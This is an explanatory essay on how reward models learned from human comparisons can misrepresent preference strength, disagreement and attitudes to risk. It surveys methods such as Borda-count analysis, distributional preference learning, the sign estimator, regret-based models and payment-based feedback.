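This error can do more harm than the one in the previous section, where an increasing transformation of one person's utility never changes her ranking of guaranteed outcomes. Here, the transformation applies to each person's utility before averaging, so the agent can pick the wrong response even when it knows exactly what each response will be.

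### When does the ranking match average utility?

Siththaranjan and colleagues give sufficient conditions for the fitted rewards to rank options by average utility. The differences between a person's utility for each option and the average utility for that option must be independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. A further mild condition rules out odd distributions. Even when these conditions hold, the gaps between the fitted rewards can be wrong.

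The condition fails whenever some responses divide people more than others. No other way of processing the votes can solve the problem in general. Suppose everyone gives one response a utility of 0, and half of them prefer a second response. In one population, the second response is worth 3 to those who prefer it and −1 to the rest, so its average utility is 1. In another population, the values are 1 and −3, so the average is −1. Both populations produce a 50–50 vote.

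Whether designers should want to maximise average utility is also debatable. Averaging requires a common unit for different people's utilities, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count limits how much any one person can affect the result. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead combine groups' preferences by a min-max regret criterion, which makes the largest loss to any group as small as possible. In the opening example, this rule would favour Y, because the 51 people would lose 1 unit each under Y, while the 49 would lose 10 each under X. But it also needs utilities that we can compare between groups.

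The Borda count has well-known weaknesses as a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists three that RLHF may share: a majority can lose out, rare but important preferences can disappear, and annotators can change the result by answering dishonestly. For example, suppose 55 annotators rank three responses as X, Y, Z and 45 rank them as Y, X, Z. If they all answer honestly, X comes first. If the 45 pretend to prefer Z to X, X wins only 55% of its comparisons with Z instead of all of them, and Y comes first.

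### An even chance of 2a or nothing

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a simulation to isolate the effect of variance. Each option is a number *a* between 0 and 1. If *a* is below 0.8, everyone gets a utility of *a*. If *a* is 0.8 or more, half of people get 2*a* and the other half get 0. The average utility is *a* in both cases, so a designer who wants to maximise it should choose the option with *a* = 1.

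We can work out the Borda counts when all pairs are equally likely. An option a below 0.8 beats all lower options, which make up a share a of the total, and beats the divisive options above 0.8 half the time, which adds 0.1. An option at 0.8 or above beats the options below 0.8 only half the time.

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.45 | 0.45 for everyone | 0.45 | 0.55 |
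| a = 0.79 | 0.79 for everyone | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| a = 0.80 | 1.6 for half of people, 0 for the rest | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| a = 1.00 | 2 for half of people, 0 for the rest | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The options at 0.79 and 0.80 have nearly the same average utility, but the second has about half the Borda count of the first. By Borda count, the option with the highest average utility ranks level with a certain utility of 0.45. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated choices, its scores closely followed the Borda count. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the learned curve as peaking just before the noisy region starts.

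An agent trained on these scores would seem very risk-averse, but it would take more risk if we changed the odds. Suppose that for options at 0.8 and above, 90% of people get a + 0.2 and the other 10% get −100. The option with a = 1 now has an average utility of −8.92, but its Borda count is 0.91, the highest of any option, because it beats every sure option 90% of the time. The agent would therefore choose it over a sure utility of 0.79.

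In both cases, the ranking depends on how often an option beats the others, not on how much it wins or loses by. The agent's apparent attitude to risk is a side effect of pooling the answers, and it needn't match the attitude of any annotator or of the designer.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of utilities for each response instead of a single score. The spread represents differences between hidden contexts, so it doesn't disappear with more data. In one version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A over B is

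P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities. Both versions find the wide spread above 0.8 in the simulation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. When the two halves are combined, the objective becomes hidden context, but the prompts still revealed it because the harmlessness half contained many meant to provoke bad behaviour. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons with the opposite objective. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to score responses.

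They collected 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each came with one safe response and one harmful response. They measured how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful. The risk-averse versions scored each response by the 1% quantile of its estimated utilities, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below.

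| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utilities, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten utilities, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

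A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful in the narrow sense, so it rates well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, and the estimated spread of its scores is wide. Scoring answers by a low quantile penalises that spread. When answers were scored by the mean instead, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, so the improvement came entirely from the risk-averse scoring.

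This is an early result from a small test. The standard model preferred the harmful response in about 47 of the 187 pairs, and the best risk-averse model did so in 25. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The designers also chose the 1% quantile themselves rather than learning it from annotators.

The estimated spreads help detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in utility that the responses explain. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined data. Hadfield-Menell considers detection the method's main use, because it can prompt designers to examine their data more closely.

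One weakness of the formula is that it treats a person's utilities for two responses as independent. Suppose two responses tell the same crude joke, but one has a spelling error. People may disagree strongly about the joke, but nearly all will prefer the correctly spelled version. If both responses had wide independent spreads, the model would predict a vote close to 50–50. Fitting the actual votes requires shrinking the spreads or exaggerating the effect of the spelling error. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that with normally distributed utilities, no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal such correlations. It argues for asking people to pick the best of three responses instead.

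### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to rank responses by their average utility, which is possible under an extra assumption. They first show how the standard fit distorts the average. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the differences in features between the two responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights, where each person counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p) over her choices, and p is her probability of choosing the first response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when she is equally likely to choose either response, and about 0.01 when she chooses one of them 99% of the time.

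People with strong preferences therefore have too little influence. If two people care about different features and their typical utility gaps are 1 and 10, the second person's preferences would have ten times the effect of the first's in a true average, but they have only about 1.9 times the effect in the fit.

The sign estimator relies on a symmetry assumption. Each person's utilities differ from the average, and Aouad and colleagues assume that every pattern of differences is as common as its exact opposite. If two responses have the same average utility, these differences cancel and the vote splits evenly. Otherwise, the response with the higher average utility wins a majority.

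The sign estimator chooses scores so that the winner has the higher score in as many comparisons as possible, rather than maximising the likelihood. Each vote counts the same however large the gap between the scores, so the estimator follows the majority on each pair as far as a single ranking allows. It would put E, F and G in the right order, although that population isn't symmetric.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. The language model GPT-4o-mini played each one, based on a real person who had answered about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers to questions from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model estimated the probability that the person would prefer one answer to the other. Aouad and colleagues fitted a utility function to each simulated person, treated the average of these functions as the true utility function, and generated votes from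 it.

With 200,000 votes, the standard fit's feature weights pointed 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this error to 41°. The share of pairs that the fit ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method has some tolerance for asymmetry. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a model to each. But the "true" utilities came from Bradley-Terry fits to a language model's estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that the method recovers what real people want.

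Symmetry is a fragile assumption. In the opening example, the gap between X and Y is 5.39 units above average for 51 people and 5.61 units below average for 49, so the distribution is almost symmetric. With noiseless votes, the sign estimator still ranks X first, because X wins 51% of the comparisons. Even when the assumption holds exactly, the majority can be too small to detect. If half of people prefer X by 11 units and half prefer Y by 9, X is better by 1 unit on average. But if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, X wins only 50.005% of the time.

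Neither method recovers how much people gain or lose. In the opening example, both put X ahead whether the 49 people lose 10 units or 1,000. If annotators also compared X with many other responses, distributional preference learning could detect that opinions about X vary widely. But once the 49 people rank X last, we can't tell from their votes how far below the others they put it. The sign estimator is meant to recover only the order of average utilities. When utility is a weighted sum of features, it can also recover the relative sizes of the weights, but the spacing then comes from assuming that form. Neither method can recover anyone's attitude to gambles, because the annotators compared definite responses.

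### Asking the same person again

Research from 2026 examines whether more answers from each person would help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three causes of an even vote: everyone may be wavering, people may have fixed but opposite preferences, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to choose. The votes look the same in all three cases, but two further measurements can tell them apart:

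| Cause of a 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person changes her answer when asked again | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fixed, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preferences | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The difference between the second and third columns measures lasting disagreement. A designer could respond to it by giving different users different answers. If people waver, the designer needs more data, and if they have no preference, the assistant may need to ask what the user wants. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data. Lack of preference may be common, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' answers reflect no underlying preference.

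Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to recover the ranking by average utility without assuming symmetry. They assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known β that is the same for everyone. If p is the probability that a person picks X over Y, her utility gap times β is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

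Here pᵏ is the chance that she picks X k times in a row, which we can estimate by asking her k times. With d answers per person we can estimate the first d terms, so a single answer gives us only the first. The number of answers needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that we want to detect. In one set of simulations, the method that needed the fewest answers used between 1 and 2.24 per person on average.

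Strong preferences make this much harder. When β times the largest possible utility gap is 10, as in the opening example with β = 1, the smallest achievable error under their formula eventually falls by only about 1.3% with each additional answer. Real datasets contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that a public chatbot leaderboard collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

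The calculation also requires a person's repeated answers to be independent. If annotators remember their earlier answers, as Davidson and Marschak suspected their students did, they will seem more certain than they are, and the calculation will exaggerate their utility gaps. If the 100 people in the opening example never waver, asking them again would show that their disagreement is permanent, but it wouldn't show that one group gains 1 and the other loses 10.

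## What happens when people err in systematic ways?

Random errors tend to cancel out as annotators make more choices, but systematic errors don't. If people regularly favour the longer of two answers, overrate their luck or ignore consequences more than a few steps away, more data only makes a designer surer of the wrong reward. She can correct for such an error only if she knows it is one, and she can't learn that from behaviour alone.

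### Preferences or mistakes?

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, even if we know exactly what she would do in every situation. They describe her by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any reward function, some planner produces her behaviour from it, because a planner can be a fixed rule that ignores the reward. Watching her in more environments therefore doesn't help.

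The usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. By that measure, three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- She wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does, and pursues it perfectly.
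- She gets a penalty of 1 for whatever she actually does, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations takes little more than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward must produce that description. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is longer without proving it, and they acknowledge that the lengths depend on the programming language. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of almost the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and keeps failing to get it.

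They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann model also contains one, that β is positive. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data can't show that people tend to choose what they want.

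Few people would dispute that assumption, but attitudes to risk are more controversial. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's puzzle. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer's agent will override the common pattern of answers if she treats it as a mistake and respect it if she treats it as a preference.

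### Errors that leave the best action unchanged

Once a designer has settled on the Boltzmann model, she can ask how wrong it may be before the agent does the wrong thing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact answer for unlimited demonstrations. The learned reward has the right optimal policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. (If several actions are equally good, she must take them equally often.) We can see why in three steps:

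1. If she takes every action at least occasionally, some set of Q values reproduces her choice probabilities exactly, and the fit finds it.
2. In that fit, the action she takes most often has the highest Q value.
3. The agent therefore picks the best action if that is the one she takes most often.

Even if a person chooses the best action most often, the frequencies of her other choices can badly misrepresent their value. Suppose she chooses the best of three actions 40% of the time, the middle one 25% and the worst one 35%. With β = 1, the fitted reward for the worst action is 0.13 below that for the best, and the reward for the middle one is 0.47 below. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward will choose the best action, but if that action becomes unavailable it will choose the worst.

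The paper proves that the learned reward ranks all policies correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann model exactly, except that their β may differ from the assumed one.

The first step also fails for pairwise comparisons, because scores can't reproduce every pattern of votes. In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z, X won both of its comparisons, but the fitted scores ranked it second.

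Neither guarantee holds if the designer assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, and chooses between a snack now, worth 1, and a meal in two steps, worth 3. The meal is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to her now, so she is more likely to choose the snack. A designer who knows what the snack is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the meal is worth 0.75/0.81 = 0.93. If both are available immediately, the agent will bring her the snack, although she values the meal three times as much.

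The paper calls this result surprising because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Wrong beliefs about the probabilities of events cause the same problem. However, both results concern getting the optimal policies exactly right. According to the paper, a small error in the discount factor or the probabilities should do only limited harm, but that analysis is left to later work.

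Even with a perfect model of the person, the right policy in one environment doesn't guarantee the right ranking of gambles in another, because demonstrations leave the rewards for single outcomes open. Suppose a demonstrator can take an adequate result for certain or gamble on a 90% chance of an excellent one and a 10% chance of failure. She gambles 75% of the time, so with β = 1 the gamble is worth ln 3 = 1.10 more than the adequate result. Two of the reward functions that fit are:

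| | Failure | Adequate | Excellent | Average for the gamble at 90% | Average for the gamble at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Second reward function | 0 | 7.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

When the chance of an excellent result is 90%, the gamble is better by 1.1 under both reward functions. If the chance falls to 60%, the agent should still gamble under the first reward function but not under the second.

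### Simulated biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations with a known true reward to measure how much a wrong model of the person worsens reward inference. They built 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a known bias acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner then calculated the exact probability of each candidate. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Spreading the probability evenly over 64 candidates gives a log loss of 4.16, and certainty about the right one gives zero.

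Each simulated bias changed one part of the calculation a rational person would use to plan. Some simulated people chose noisily, some were too optimistic, some gave extra weight to losses and some looked only a few steps ahead.

When the learner knew the exact bias, every type except the distorted view of gains and losses led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality. A rational person can behave the same way under different rewards, and the learner then cannot tell from her behaviour which one she has. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of an even guess. With drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

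Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice with β = 10 made the learner's estimate of the reward far worse than the biases themselves did. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial estimate. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a distant one. The learner assumes that she considered both and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

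Optimism can make the resulting agent reckless. Chan and colleagues' optimist multiplies the probability of each result by exp(ω × its value), which favours good luck in the same way as weighting whole trajectories. With ω = 3.16, one of the strengths they tested, she treats an even chance of 1 or nothing as a 96% chance of 1. If the learner assumes that she knows the odds and measures the prize against a sure reward of 0.5, it will value the prize at 1.92 instead of 1. It will then give up the sure reward for any chance of the prize above 26%, although the right threshold is 50%.

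The learner didn't need a perfect model of a person's bias to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. It often did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and it also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness. But each simulated person had a single bias from a short list, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, including some nobody has identified.

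### Overestimating β

Even if people follow the Boltzmann formula, a designer may assume the wrong β. If rewards can take any size, this error only rescales them. The error matters when something else fixes their scale, such as a list of candidate reward functions.

Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely at first, and each rates a different one of two options as better by 1 unit. The person picks the truly better option 60% of the time, so β is 0.41. If she answers five times, there is a 32% chance that most of her answers are wrong. When three of the five are wrong, a robot that uses the correct β gives the true candidate a probability of 40%. A robot that assumes β = 10 gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and so has almost no reason to hedge.

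In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it in simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. They also proved that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend guessing low when β is uncertain.

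Underestimating β does harm if the robot also decides what to ask. In one experiment, the simulated person was careful when comparing options (β = 10) and careless when demonstrating (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly because it underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons.

A better approach is to estimate β by asking people to act on a reward that the designer already knows. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on simulated people with biases that no value of β describes exactly. The method reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from caring only about the most intense moment of an experience, but it didn't help with optimism. The β that best fit optimists changed from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on the known reward didn't carry over to others.

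Even when the Boltzmann model matched people's behaviour well, the match did not always identify their reward. With extremely short-sighted people, the model matched their behaviour about equally well under all the candidate rewards.

In a further test, seven real people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, where people seldom made mistakes. The test was small, and it depended on people being able to adopt someone else's reward on request, which is easy in a grid of coloured squares but harder when judging which of two essays is better.

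### Giving biased answers a lower β

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the 2026 proposal mentioned earlier, takes this further by varying β from one comparison to the next. To see when this should help, suppose annotators compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one 200 times. In half the comparisons, the two are equally long, and the accurate answer wins 80% of the time. In the other half, the inaccurate answer is longer, and the accurate one wins 30% of the time.

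| Comparisons in the data | Fitted advantage of accuracy, β = 1 throughout | Fitted advantage of accuracy, β = 0.2 for the biased half |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Only the biased half | −0.85 | −4.24 |

In the first row, the lower β reduces the influence of the biased judgments, and the result moves close to the 1.39 that the equal-length comparisons would give alone. In the second row, the lower β makes the error five times as large, because an annotator modeled as less reliable would pick the inaccurate answer 70% of the time only if they preferred it very strongly. A penalty on large scores would limit the error, but the sign would still be wrong. Lowering β therefore works only if the data also contain better judgments about the same difference.

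### Errors that persist

The Boltzmann model also treats a person's errors as independent, as if she decided afresh each time. Suppose she walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter, and we want to know which she prefers. If she takes her preferred route 90% of the time and decides separately each day, the four days favour A by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. If she picked a route once and then kept to it out of habit, the four days count as a single choice and favour A by only 9 to 1.

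Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, represent such habits by applying the exponential to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The person draws one policy, good or bad, and sticks to it. Each action we see then tells us more about which policy she drew, so after a few days on route A the model predicts route A again.

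They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and the task was to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on a large set of human games, although it had to adapt to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

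Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour. This is too strong in general, because a model can get most frequencies wrong and still identify the best action. But in their examples, players took the same suboptimal action every time they returned to a certain situation, which violates even the weaker condition for robustness. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, but they didn't test this.

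The same problem can arise in language-model training. If an annotator always picks the longer answer, 1,000 of her labels may reflect a single habit. A standard fit treats them as separate pieces of evidence that length is valuable, and assigns that conclusion correspondingly high confidence.

### Do people judge the result or the decision?

A designer can also be wrong about what people are comparing. Designers usually assume that annotators shown two clips of an agent's behaviour compare the total reward within each clip, known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because nothing bad has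 happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the expected reward that a person or agent gives up by not acting optimally:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) has the same meaning as before, and V(s) is its highest value over the actions in state s. The probability that a person prefers one clip to another is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, so it has positive regret even if the ticket wins, whereas the partial return of a winning ticket is high.

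The difference matters for what we can learn about risk. In another of their examples, a safe action gives 0, and a risky action gives an even chance of a win or a loss of 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better by 0.5 on average, and if it is worth 9, it is worse by 0.5. With β = 1, the two models give these choice rates:

| Comparison | By partial return, win worth 11 | By partial return, win worth 9 | By regret, win worth 11 | By regret, win worth 9 |
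|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning clip chosen over safe clip | 99.998% | 99.99% | 62% | 38% |
| Losing clip chosen over safe clip | 0.005% | 0.005% | 62% | 38% |

If people judge by partial return, we would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell whether the risk is worth taking, and we couldn't tell at all if they never made mistakes. If they judge by regret, most comparisons will favor the better action. Knox and colleagues explain that these are preferences between lotteries, so they can reveal a cardinal utility.

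Confusing the two kinds of judgement can be dangerous in either direction. Suppose the win is worth 11 and people judge by regret, but the designer assumes they judge by partial return. Winning and losing clips both beat the safe clip 62% of the time, so the fitted reward is 0.5 for both winning and losing. The agent therefore takes the risky action. That is correct at these odds, but the agent will still do so if the chance of winning falls to 10% and the true average is −7.9.

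Suppose people judge clips by partial return, but the designer assumes they judge by regret. If winning and losing clips are equally common, people prefer the risky action in half of its comparisons with the safe one. The fitted model therefore rates the two actions as equally good, whether a loss is 10 or 10,000.

Partial return has another weakness in tasks that can end early. If an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and will avoid the goal.

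To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues had crowd workers compare clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid, where it gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better and led to better policies. This is evidence that people consider where the agent is heading. But no action's result depended on chance, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge a gamble that happened to succeed.

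Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the design of the question can influence which they do. If so, a designer could get people to judge more as her model assumes instead of changing the model to fit them, perhaps by asking which decision was better rather than which result. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that people could learn to give deliberately short-sighted demonstrations, because these reveal more about their rewards.

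### When people have wrong beliefs

The regret model requires people to know which decisions are good. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly believes a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A designer who assumes she judged the decision correctly will infer that she values the left edge.

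Their alternative is the bootstrapped return. The score of a clip is

Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T)

where s_T is the state in which the clip ends, and V is now the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow, right or wrong. The learner fits r and V together, then discards V and plans with r and its own knowledge of the environment.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. They compared short clips and often made different choices. The learner recovered the same reward from both, needing roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the clips being compared ended in the same place, because V then cancels out.

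Marklund and Van Roy also examine whether the learned reward matches people's preferences when the designer assumes the wrong score and data are unlimited:

| How people choose | Designer assumes partial return | Designer assumes regret | Designer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct |
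| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row, but it needs people's beliefs to stay the same while they answer. If someone learns halfway through that the walls are solid, her V changes even though her goals don't, so no single V will fit both halves of her answers.

They also prove that, under two axioms, a reward recovered in this way ranks lotteries correctly, even though people compare only definite clips. This is possible, despite the earlier finding that such comparisons leave attitudes to risk open, because lengths of time can serve the same purpose as probabilities. If the traveller from the first section is indifferent between four days in Bangkok and three days in Cardiff plus one in Amsterdam, daily rewards of 0 for Amsterdam, 3 for Bangkok and 4 for Cardiff fit her preferences, and nobody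 had to offer her a lottery.

The first axiom then links her preferences about dividing time to her preferences about gambles by assuming that she ranks lotteries by their expected total reward. A traveller violates it if she is happy to divide her days between Cardiff and Amsterdam but refuses to let a coin toss decide where she spends the whole trip. The second axiom implies that she expects the events in a clip to affect the future only temporarily. Marklund and Van Roy extend the theorem to some other cases by adding imaginary states, but as it stands the axiom doesn't suit someone comparing clips when one of them ends with a fatal accident.

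## What kinds of feedback could reveal strength of preference and attitude to risk?

If annotators only say which of two responses is better, a designer has to use a choice model to infer how much better it is. She could instead ask annotators how much better it is, look for signs of how strong their preference is in the way they answer, or offer them gambles. Gambles give the most direct evidence about attitudes to risk but are the hardest to interpret.

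### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model. Suppose a developer must choose between two language models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives a better answer to a medical question, and the second writes a better poem.

1. One developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers the first model. Another cares more about the poem and prefers the second.
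2. Both developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would produce identical sets of comparisons, however many they made.
3. A training method that sees only the comparisons must return the same model to both developers, so it fails one of them.

The proof assumes that people answer without error. If they made mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal the sizes of the gaps. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works in practice, because how often people choose one option over another is a poor measure of how much the choice matters to them, and datasets rarely include the same pair more than once.

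Training trades some prompts off against others. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model by direct preference optimisation and tracked its loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Their remedy is to ask for a price. An annotator picks the better response and states the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is her answer, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, training minimises

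Σ [r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − w]²

If she would pay $5 to correct a medical error and $1 to improve a clumsy sentence, the fitted gaps are 5 and 1, even if she would choose the better response every time in both cases. The reward still has a free constant for each prompt, but the gaps for different prompts are now on a common scale.

Five annotators gave over 25,000 such judgements. Some questions used a reference improvement worth 1 unit instead of money. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's answers by their standard deviation, so that someone who names high prices for everything doesn't dominate. The annotators reported that naming a price made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer. Their answers matched about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

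A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry assumption, so the payments aren't just noise. However, only the first model was trained to predict payments, so it was likely to have some advantage, and the test can't show whether the payments are right.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the logistic curve describes the noise when people choose between one pair of responses and doesn't restrict how the gap between responses varies from pair to pair.

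They then compared training on payments with ordinary direct preference optimisation:

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that annotators prefer | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Scores the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
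| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the best evidence. Whitfill and Slocum had annotators choose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts, then checked which model each training method favoured. The methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In 92% of those 48, training on payments favoured a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other, compared with 33% for training on comparisons. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which makes a favourable result more likely.

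The other rows come from training a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the real payments. Most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they depend heavily on the KL penalty weight η. With η at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model trained on payments scored the preferred response higher 65% of the time, and the model trained on comparisons did so 50% of the time. With η at 0.25, both figures fell to 34%. The pattern across rows is more informative than any single figure. Training on payments helped with expensive mistakes but did worse on style.

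In a simulation where another reward model supplied the true reward gaps between options, training on the gaps produced 50% more average reward than training only on which option was better. This shows the value of accurate information about strength of preference, but real annotators can't supply it without error.

### Does a payment measure utility?

Nobody in the study had to pay, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. If people overstate every payment by the same factor, the ratios between gaps stay correct. But they may overstate some payments more than others, for example by offering a large sum to correct a dangerous claim because they want to sound concerned and won't have to pay it.

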